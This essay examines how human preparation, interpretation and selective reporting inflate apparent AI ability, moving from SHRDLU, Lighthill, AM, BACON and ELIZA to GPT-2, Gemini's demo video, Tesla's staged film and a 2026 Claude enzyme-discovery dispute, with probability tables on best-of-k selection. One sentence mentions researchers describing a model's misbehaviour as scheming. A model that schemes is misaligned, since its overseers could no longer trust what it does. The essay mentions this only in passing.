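A program for stacking blocks, however, can avoid trying every arrangement by putting each misplaced block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, so this plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Slaney and Thiébaux (1996), in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, showed that several methods of this sort take time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second, although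 that many blocks have far more arrangements than the observable universe has atoms.

Finding the shortest plan is much harder, because the planner has to work out which blocks to set aside so that as many others as possible can go straight to their final places. Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays reasonably fast on every large case. But a robot tidying a table can usually do without the shortest plan.

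The number of arrangements can't by itself explain why small-world methods failed to extend. A program that searches blindly will fail when there are too many arrangements to try, but one with the right piece of knowledge can often avoid the search. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gives an example from John McCarthy, which asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A program could spend a very long time trying placements. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no.

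### What a closed world leaves out

A programmer can supply the useful knowledge about toy blocks by hand. SHRDLU's list of facts about its scene was complete, so when a search for a steeple found nothing, the program could safely answer that there was none. Only the robot's own actions changed the scene, so the program didn't have to account for any other changes. A user could tell the program which blocks they owned and then ask about them, but hardly anything followed from owning a block, since nobody in that world could sell, lend or steal one.

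Minsky and Papert acknowledged that any six-year-old understood more about time, causes, intentions and ownership than any program of the day. Describing the common sense needed to get to the airport could fill a small book, and each new subject would fill another. They hoped that new problems would eventually need only a few extra facts, but said they had "no right to expect this" until a program had the breadth of knowledge that a child picks up in elementary school. Michie made the same point with Winograd's sentences about the councilmen and the women. He wrote that a reader needs knowledge "reaching into almost every corner of social and political life" to decide who "they" refers to.

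Michie also separated the two obstacles using a distinction from McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. A program needs enough facts for the answer to follow from them, and it needs a way to find the answer in a reasonable time. A program that lacks background knowledge doesn't have enough facts, and the combinatorial explosion makes the search take too long. Adding the missing facts can make the search even longer.

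Michie's example was perhaps the simplest world that anyone had seriously studied. A blind robot can go between two places, pick something up and let it go. Everything at the first place is red, and the robot has to get a red thing to the second. The plan is obvious to a person: empty the hand, go to the first place, pick something up and go to the second. To derive it by formal logic, the program also needs statements of everything that each action leaves unchanged, for instance that letting go of one object doesn't move the others. He reported that these extra statements made the automatic reasoning unmanageable even in this toy problem.

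### Lighthill's case against general methods

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI funding, and its chairman asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey the next year, with several responses, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

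Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called "building robots". He included programs that stacked blocks or played chess in the bridge, even if they had no physical robot. He saw respectable though disappointing progress in the first two categories and general failure in the third.

His argument started from the hope that researchers would find methods that worked on many problems. In practice, he said, programs succeeded only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. The best chess programs depended on a formula for judging positions that people had worked out from their own experience of the game. Methods without such knowledge ran into the combinatorial explosion as the store of facts grew. He concluded that the programmer deserved most of the credit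 for success in a narrow area, and that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

SHRDLU was the hardest case for this view because it had renewed some researchers' optimism, and Lighthill discussed it in a postscript. He praised Winograd's thesis highly and thought it had opened a new direction in the psychology of language. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had barely been enough for a slow conversation about a table top. That world was also small enough for the program to resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about it. He wrote that an attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

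Lighthill gave no estimate of how the work would grow with each new subject, so he did not show that the combinatorial explosion would stop the method elsewhere. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who replied in the same volume, called this part of the case almost "an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far better use of knowledge would limit the explosion. The report nevertheless contributed to a loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

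### Replies from McCarthy and Michie

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy (1974) objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The word "heuristic", which Lighthill used for stored human knowledge, usually meant a device for reducing that explosion. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose theorem provers. He thought Lighthill had missed the harder problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. He didn't expect programs to acquire much knowledge for themselves until researchers had made progress on that problem.

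Lighthill had also praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, which was built by ordinary engineering methods and had a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that the system had radio signals giving its exact position and a straight runway that other people kept clear. He said that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI. The landing system was reliable because engineers had turned the airport into something like a micro-world, an approach that works wherever people can control the surroundings.

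McCarthy complained that much of the work in AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact that it did, often without a coherent account of how. He wanted researchers to explain why a chess program had missed the right move, and what kind of position had caused the mistake. Unlike a list of successes, such an explanation helps a reader judge where else the program will fail.

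Michie's reply, printed alongside Lighthill's survey, compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel. Engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas in aerodynamics, so it would be silly to judge one by whether it can fly. This is a good defence of small worlds as places for experiments. But engineers can use aerodynamics to convert measurements on a model wing into predictions for a full-sized one. Michie acknowledged that the equivalent science for AI was "at a primitive stage", so nobody could calculate what a success with ten blocks implied for a kitchen or a court case.

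### Dreyfus's argument that small worlds are not pieces of the real one

Lighthill thought that extending small-world programs would take too much computing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought the plan was wrong in principle. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later restated the case in Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Their argument has four steps:

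1. People make sense of everyday situations by relying on a shared background of purposes, skills and practices.
2. Specialised areas of life, such as business or the theatre, depend on that background. Someone who did not understand wanting or owning could not understand a sale.
3. A micro-world is a set of facts that a programmer has cut off from this background.
4. Joining several micro-worlds gives a larger set of facts, but the background is still missing.

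The Dreyfus brothers accepted that physicists often start with a simple, isolated system and gradually add to it. This works because the same laws govern the simple system and the complicated one. Minsky and Papert's engineer could rely on such laws too, but the brothers saw no reason to expect them in everyday life.

An opponent can attack the fourth step by proposing to write the background down too. Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts might be enough. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the background consists of skills that nobody can turn into facts and rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested this might be true. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years, for example, may learn how they typically behave and how to respond without having any theory of them. Their main evidence was that attempts to write common sense down had made no progress for a decade,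 which is good evidence against those attempts but weaker evidence against every future one.

Hubert Dreyfus also accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the assumption that all work on intelligent programs lies along one continuous path to AI, so any improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Climbing brings the monkey slightly closer to the moon but cannot get it there.

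### Papert's reply about size

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers before the dispute over micro-worlds began, but some of its objections also apply to the argument above. Papert said that Dreyfus inferred from the failures of particular programs that no program could succeed. He also objected that Dreyfus, who had by then lost to a chess program, asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a given computer could play.

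Papert objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. He argued that if the machines of the 1950s failed at a task because they had too little capacity, a machine with a million times as much might succeed.

The reply that computers would become more powerful is weak for blind search. A computer that could just manage to list every arrangement of ten blocks could manage only fourteen blocks with a million times the capacity. Extra capacity helps far more if it makes a different method practical, and that possibility was a real gap in Dreyfus's case. But it did not help the micro-world programme much, because SHRDLU would still have been limited to blocks on a bigger computer.

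### What language models changed

Much of Lighthill's case no longer holds, because language models can talk about almost any subject and can usually work out who "they" refers to in new sentences like the ones about the councilmen. The models calculate each next word from values set in training, without searching through combinations of stored facts. Lighthill correctly predicted that the combinatorial explosion would defeat methods that relied on searching ever larger stores of facts, but he was wrong to think it would prevent wide-ranging conversation by any method. He was more accurate about timing, reporting a general view that systems able to learn and use a large body of knowledge were unlikely in the twentieth century, and they did not arrive until later.

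Dreyfus's record is also mixed. Nobody wrote common sense down as a workable set of facts and rules, and the successful systems learned from examples, so his objection to the hand-written approach stands. But he and his brother expected neural networks to have trouble with common sense too. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argued that a network would have to share the human brain's size, architecture and socialisation to generalise as people do. They told what they called a legend about a network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

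Networks still learn such shortcuts, but language models usually take ordinary requests the way people mean them, despite having neither a human brain's architecture nor a childhood. A defender of the Dreyfus brothers could say that the models were socialised second-hand, through text by people who had grown up in the everyday world. That may be true, but it would mean that much of the background can be learned from text, which the brothers' view gave little reason to expect.

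Papert was right that far more capacity could change what was possible, but it did so in language models, which rely on multilayer networks, a method he and Minsky had doubted. In 1972 they wrote that "virtually nothing" was known about what one kind of two-layer network could compute, and that they believed it could do little more than a one-layer network. Minsky and Papert were also right that a program would need very broad knowledge before it could handle new problems easily. Researchers supplied that breadth all at once with huge collections of text, without having to join one small world to another.

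One success does not show that the same method will go further, which is why the first-step fallacy is a mistake, but some first steps do lead further. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy included a description of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". Researchers later trained larger networks in much the same way and added further training, and the resulting models could do a far wider range of tasks. SHRDLU and GPT-3 both had impressive demonstrations, but only GPT-3's method kept producing better results as researchers scaled it up. To tell which method would keep improving, readers needed to see results from the same method at several sizes.

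## Human work hidden in the input and the interpretation

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his doctorate at Stanford University in 1976. He gave it some simple ideas about sets, and it appeared to reach number theory from them, although he had not given it any concept of numbers. Researchers then argued about how much of the mathematics came from the program and how much from Lenat, his programming language and the people who read the output.

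### AM's route from sets to prime numbers

AM started with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, equality and the union of two sets. Each concept was a record with slots for a definition, examples, related concepts and a number rating its worth. Many slots were empty at first. Lenat also wrote about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for filling the slots, creating new concepts and judging which results were interesting.

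The program kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of set union, and gave each a priority. It took the highest-priority task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These could create new concepts and add new tasks to the agenda. The program then took the next task.

AM got to numbers by testing pairs of lists for equality. Few pairs passed, so a heuristic led AM to try looser tests, one of which accepted any two lists of the same length. AM then replaced every item in a list with the same symbol. This made lists of the same length identical, so they could serve as whole numbers. Joining two of them gave addition. Multiplication followed, and running it backwards gave the divisors of a number. Another heuristic, to look at extreme cases, led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

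Lenat reported that AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM had no way to prove either. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep".

### What the thesis left unclear

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) compared these claims with Lenat's description of his program, AM. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They saw AM as one case of a wider habit in AI of building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, so nobody else could build on the work.

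Lenat agreed with this general complaint and conceded many of the details. His thesis listed more than 240 separate heuristics, but he had often coded several together as one block, so the program had about 150, some of them very large. He also agreed that some passages the critics found obscure were central to how AM worked, because they dealt with writing and testing tiny programs. He had called some of this code "hacks", by which he said he meant knowledge about programming, with nothing tailored to mathematics or to AM's results. But he maintained that the main cycle worked as he had described it.

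He may have been right about the hacks, but readers of the thesis could not check. A short general rule that leads to the primes is impressive, but a large block of code might already contain much of the route to them, and an English summary of that code can look just like a short general rule.

### Why small changes to Lisp produced mathematics

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, offered a new explanation, which the journal printed directly after the critique. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language designed around mathematical functions. Many mathematical concepts take only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to those lines often produces another meaningful concept.

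The step to numbers shows how this works. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal can have three parts:

1. If either list has run out, check that both have.
2. Otherwise, compare the first items.
3. Apply the whole test again to the remaining items.

Without part 2, the test no longer checks the items. It succeeds whenever both lists run out together, so it now tests for equal length. A program with no concept of number can therefore arrive at the basis of counting by deleting parts, though some of the credit for this belongs to McCarthy.

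The same explanation accounts for why AM did not keep going. It needed new heuristics for the subjects it had reached, but each heuristic took a lot of Lisp code to express, and small changes to that code mostly produced useless heuristics.

In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations Lenat had given for AM's performance. In his thesis, Lenat credited the heuristics; in his paper with Brown, he credited the way AM represented concepts. In a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, he blamed the program's limits on a lack of everyday knowledge. Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously, so researchers still did not know why AM had worked. He called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure".

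He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts led to so many interesting results that even a blind search would find them. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already written a set of operations that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other concepts by brute force. This is good evidence that a program can reach those concepts without AM's heuristics. But Shen knew which concepts AM had found when he designed his operations, so he could have built in the answers too.

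### EURISKO and the fleet tournaments

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts that it could study and change. He designed a new language for it so that small changes to a heuristic would usually make sense. AM had in effect got the same advantage for mathematical concepts by luck, from Lisp. He tried EURISKO on eight subjects, including number theory, circuit design and a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under a fixed budget.

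EURISKO's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Other people had written the rules and designed the opposing fleets, so the wins were much better evidence that the fleets were good than a transcript Lenat had picked. But they couldn't show who had designed the fleets. Lenat had regularly gone through the program's results, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

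Few people built on either program. Haase, who was developing a successor called CYRANO, wrote in 1987 that no generation of "automated super-mathematicians" had appeared. He credited Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems, because AI researchers usually dropped a project after showing "a handful of examples". Lenat turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

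### BACON and the ready-made table

Unlike AM, which generated its own examples, BACON looked for laws in numbers that people gave it. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon from the late 1970s. Its best-known result was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). BACON's main rules were to consider the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, to consider their product if one rose as the other fell, and to report a law if a quantity stayed constant.

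The table applies these rules to four planets, with distances and times relative to the Earth's:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant.

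David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the researchers had done the hard part before BACON started. Kepler had to choose distance and period from everything astronomers had recorded or imagined about the planets, and he had been looking for a pattern in their orbits for more than twenty years when he found this one. The researchers gave BACON only those two columns of numbers. The three critics said much the same about programs that found analogies, such as one between an atom and the solar system, in descriptions that people had written for them.

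Simon had evidence in BACON's favour. He and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they measured, and four found Kepler's law using methods that resembled BACON's. Simon's group argued that BACON modelled one stage of discovery and that other programs could model the other stages. Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and colleagues defended the analogy programs in a similar way in 1998. They said that some of these programs had worked on descriptions produced by other software, and that Hofstadter's own program, Copycat, depended on a hand-built world of letter strings.

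The experiment supports both sides. BACON's rules seem to be a fair model of how people fit a formula to a table. But if four of 14 people can find the law when given the table, fitting the formula was probably not what delayed Kepler. BACON did find the formula, but the claim that it "rediscovered Kepler's third law" is misleading about what the discovery involved.

Lenat (1983) pointed out in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that a program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator could never discover more than Newtonian physics. He also warned that BACON and AM both relied on the same pattern-noticing rules working in most subjects, which had held only "so far".

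### What ELIZA's users supplied

People can also supply the intelligence when they interpret a program's output. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and put some of the pieces into a stock reply. For a sentence containing "you", some other words and then "me", one such reply was "What makes you think I … you?" If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule would have worked equally well with a made-up verb in place of "hate".

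In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM), the software engineer David Parnas recalls that some users of ELIZA believed they were talking to a person, while others knew it was a program and still wanted to consult it. Yet ELIZA had no information about the subjects it discussed and drew no conclusions from what people told it.

Weizenbaum had chosen psychotherapy because it hides ignorance well. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's questions had no purpose except the one the user assumed. Weizenbaum never claimed that the program was intelligent, and according to Parnas he meant to show that a program could pass as human without intelligence.

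### Replacing the names

Programmers can mislead themselves in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics" when programmers used them for parts of a program that might not do what the names describe. He advised a researcher who had called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034, then try to convince people that G0034 carried out some part of understanding (quoted in the web note *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

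One of his examples, which the essay *Truly Part of You* retells, was a program that recorded happiness as a state of mind by linking two labels. Suppose the program also has a fact about Mary and a rule about awareness:

| | Meaningful names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) | G1070(G1071, G1073) |
| Fact | HAS(MARY, HAPPINESS) | G1074(G1075, G1071) |
| Rule | If IS-A(x, STATE-OF-MIND) and HAS(p, x), add AWARE-OF(p, x) | If G1070(x, G1073) and G1074(p, x), add G1076(p, x) |
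| Result | AWARE-OF(MARY, HAPPINESS) | G1076(G1075, G1071) |

On the left, the program seems to know that happy people are aware of their happiness. On the right, it does exactly the same thing, but a reader sees only a rule that copies a pair of labels from one list to another. The reader supplied everything else from their own knowledge of happiness.

Some programs survive renaming much better. If someone renamed "steeple" in SHRDLU, the program would still stack two green cubes and a pyramid, and an onlooker could work out what the new name meant. A mathematician could also recognise AM's primes under any name, because they are numbers with exactly two divisors. But AM's measure of how "interesting" a concept was would become an unnamed score, and Lenat would have to show that it picked out what mathematicians care about. Lenat noted that AM and EURISKO had trouble inventing names much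 better than G followed by digits, and that people often supplied more evocative ones.

The test has limits. BACON would pass easily because its rules used only the numbers, but people still prepared its input by hand. Nobody writes meaningful names into a neural network's internals, so the danger with these systems lies mostly in how people describe them afterwards, for instance when researchers call a model's misbehaviour scheming.

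McDermott also mocked researchers who described a program's shortcomings as if that were as good as writing the next version. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, thought this habit still discouraged further research 33 years later. Readers may credit those researchers with a program that does not exist.

### What Parnas found when he tried the programs

Parnas studied at Carnegie Mellon when some of the field's founders taught there. In 1967 he sat on the committee for a doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood both drawings and English. A user could draw shapes with a light pen and then ask, for example, whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. The program worked when its author demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that "the system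 was not designed for antagonistic users".

Simon's answer is fair if the thesis claimed only that such a program was possible. But someone who draws a few shapes and asks about them is hardly an enemy, and a program that "understands" drawings should be able to handle one person's tests. Unlike the audience for a staged product video, Parnas could choose the next input. But he doesn't say how many times he tried, so his account shows that the program failed several times, not how often it would have failed for an ordinary user.

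Around 1964 another student, Robert Dupchak, built a box that played penny matching, in which one player tries to guess whether the other will show heads or tails. It consistently beat the people who tried it, and they thought it must be very intelligent. The box only recorded an opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. Parnas says that anyone who knew this could beat it, so its winning record depended on opponents not knowing how it worked.

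In a third case, a research laboratory had a contract to replace the assistants on an assembly line with a robot. Workers threw their tools into a box after use, and an assistant found each tool when somebody needed it again. The laboratory's vision programs could not pick out a tool from the heap, so the researchers had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded its location. Parnas approves of this as engineering, and the factory got what it needed. But a visitor who saw only the robot fetching tools might well conclude that it could find them by sight.

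### How much of the enzyme search was Claude's

A dispute in 2026 raised the same questions about a far more capable system. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said Claude had done so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats that resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

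*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, is Anthropic's technical account. The researchers chose reverse transcriptases as a test case and set Claude agents, copies of the model that run code and work through a task on their own, to survey them. The survey took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

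Anthropic's descriptions of the human role vary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the announcement limited the human role to the first prompt and the laboratory work. According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but in the next phase the researchers "directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

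Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published the finding. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre first worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre later said he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" implied.

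Other scientists disagreed about how to divide the credit. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought there had been a real change, because an agent given a broad direction had judged for itself what mattered in the data.

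Mestre's earlier work affects who was first, but it doesn't count against Claude having noticed the repeats if Claude had no access to it. The transcripts are direct evidence that Claude noticed them, and better evidence than anyone had about AM. The researchers' choice of where to look is harder to assess. According to their report, bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and RNA that doesn't code for protein, so the researchers had sent the agents to a promising place. The prompt's wording matters too, since asking for anything unusual would leave much more to Claude than asking for partner genes and repeats. Someone could measure this human contribution by rerunning the agents with a vaguer prompt or a less promising family of enzymes. They could also run an ordinary repeat-finding program on the same DNA to see how many candidates it flags and whether this system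 stands out among them.

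## Choosing which outputs to show

Even if researchers give a system no help, they can mislead readers by running it many times and showing only the best result. This is easy with language models because the same prompt can produce a different text each time. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one of the likelier words at random. Readers see a real, unedited output but can't tell how many others the researchers discarded.

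### One success in 25 attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts, so its author will almost always have a successful output to publish.

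| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a paper prints one excellent answer, and a reader wants to know whether the system succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. If the author ran the system once, a 90% success rate makes that answer nine times as likely as a 10% rate does, so this single example is fair evidence for the higher rate. If the author ran it 25 times and kept the best answer, a system with a 90% rate would almost certainly produce an excellent one, but a system with a 10% rate would still have a 93% chance. The excellent answer is then only about 1.08 times as likely under the higher rate, so it should barely change the reader's mind.

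If the author doesn't give the number of attempts, the reader has to guess it. A reader who thinks 1 and 25 are equally likely gets a ratio of about 1.8. One who suspects the author kept trying until the system succeeded gets a ratio of 1, much as with the twenty hand-picked successes discussed earlier.

The formula overstates the benefit of retrying if a system tends to repeat its mistakes. It also treats every output as a success or a failure, but stories and pictures vary in quality. An author who picks the best of ten stories will, on average, print one that is better than about 91% of what the system writes.

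Showing the best of 25 attempts is fair if users will also make 25 attempts and can recognise the best one. A programmer with a good set of tests can recognise the best code, but someone who asks a medical question usually can't recognise the best answer, because they would need to know it already.

### GPT-2's unicorns

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI claimed that it could continue a variety of prompts with text that felt "close to human quality" and stayed coherent for a page or more. For one sample, a person wrote two sentences about scientists who had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the text as a news story about an evolutionary biologist who comes across the herd. The story stays on topic and keeps a journalistic tone, but the unicorns have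 four horns in its second sentence.

OpenAI disclosed that it picked this story from ten samples. A model that wrote a story this good only 7% of the time would have about an even chance of producing at least one in ten tries. OpenAI also wrote that a good sample generally took "a few tries". About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do poorly on technical subjects. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" in choosing what to display, but said it believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative".

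Readers could check this, because OpenAI also printed unselected samples. It randomly chose web pages that the model had not seen and showed how the largest and smallest versions of the model continued each one. The largest version continued a military history in the original's style, but its text includes a captain who was born in 1829 and joined the army in 1836. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling method, so anyone could draw a random sample and count the good ones. Outsiders needed this data because OpenAI was withholding the full model for fear of misuse.

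GPT-2 also looked less capable in OpenAI's test results than in the unicorn story. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Among the 1% of questions on which it was most confident, it got 63.1% right. OpenAI printed the 30 most confident answers and labelled them that way, and without the label a reader would have thought GPT-2 was well informed.

OpenAI's claim was accurate when read with its remark about "a few tries", and later language models could write coherent pages on the first attempt.

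### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini model with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini", in which the model appeared to watch a person's hands and talk with them about what they were doing. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's outputs. But the conversation had not taken place aloud or in real time. Android Authority quoted a Google spokesperson as saying the company made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Gizmodo added that the prompts Google had used differed from those in the video.

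Google itself disclosed much of this in *How it's Made* (2023), a post for software developers that describes the prompts it used. One example is a secret message in a picture, with the remark "We have gotten Gemini to solve it". The remark doesn't include the number of attempts.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Google's Gemini project, defended the video. He wrote that all the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* drew attention to the word "could". Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, also defended the video, calling it "completely real", as Robison reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023).

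The outputs may well have been real, but someone at Google had chosen which frames to send. Choosing the frame where a gesture is clearest does part of the model's task, much as BACON's researchers did part of Kepler's work when they chose the two columns of numbers. A model processing live video has to find that frame itself. The video was therefore evidence that Gemini could interpret selected pictures with the help of written prompts, but not that it could follow events as they happened or reply at the speed of conversation.

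Google later published examples that readers could check more easily, though it still chose which ones to show. *7 examples of Gemini's multimodal capabilities in action* shows the prompts next to the responses. One prompt is a request for tables of Google's revenue over fifteen quarters, and a reader can compare the figures with the company's accounts or give the model the same task. By 2025 the Gemini app could hold a spoken conversation about live pictures from a phone's camera, which was something like what the video had shown.

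### Tesla's self-driving film

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X car driving through streets and along a highway, then parking. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)", according to Fortune (2023).

InsideEVs' *Tesla Staged 2016 Self-Driving Demo Video, Senior Engineer Testifies* reports that Tesla's team prepared for the drive by making a 3D map of a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking itself. The film left out these failures, and Musk didn't mention them in his public comments.

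The staging of Tesla's Autopilot video took years to become public. Anonymous Tesla employees discussed the video's route in a 2021 *New York Times* article, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Employee Testifies Autopilot Video Was Actually Staged*. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, gave a fuller account in July 2022, when he testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony the following January. According to the Reuters story, reprinted by KSL as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, the video showed the car stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, which the system Tesla had deployed could not do.

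A long drive is well suited to this kind of selection because one clean run hides many small risks. Suppose a route has ten difficult places and a car gets through each of them 80% of the time. It will complete the route without help about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and there is a 94% chance that at least one of 25 runs will be clean. The film of that run would show no mistakes, even though the car fails at each difficult place one time in five. These numbers are invented, but they show why viewers would have learned more from the number of runs and driver interventions than from the film.

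Elluswamy testified that Tesla had intended "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016. Musk reportedly told staff much the same, but The Drive noted that the film's opening text described Autopilot in the present tense. Like Vinyals, Elluswamy was defending a forecast, while viewers had seen what looked like a working product. The film was weak evidence even for the forecast, because a car that relies on a detailed map of one route can't drive the same way elsewhere until someone maps those roads.

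The lawsuit concerned a former Apple engineer who died in 2018 while using Autopilot in his Model X. A single crash or film can't show how often the system fails. But in 2023, more than six years after Musk's claim of "no human input at all", Tesla was still telling customers to watch the road and be ready to take over.

### How many problems OpenAI tried

In 2026 OpenAI announced new mathematical results on several occasions, and disclosed different amounts about its failures.

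| Date | Problems tried | Successes reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10 | about 5 | about 50% |
| Summer | not stated | 10 | unknown |
| October | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

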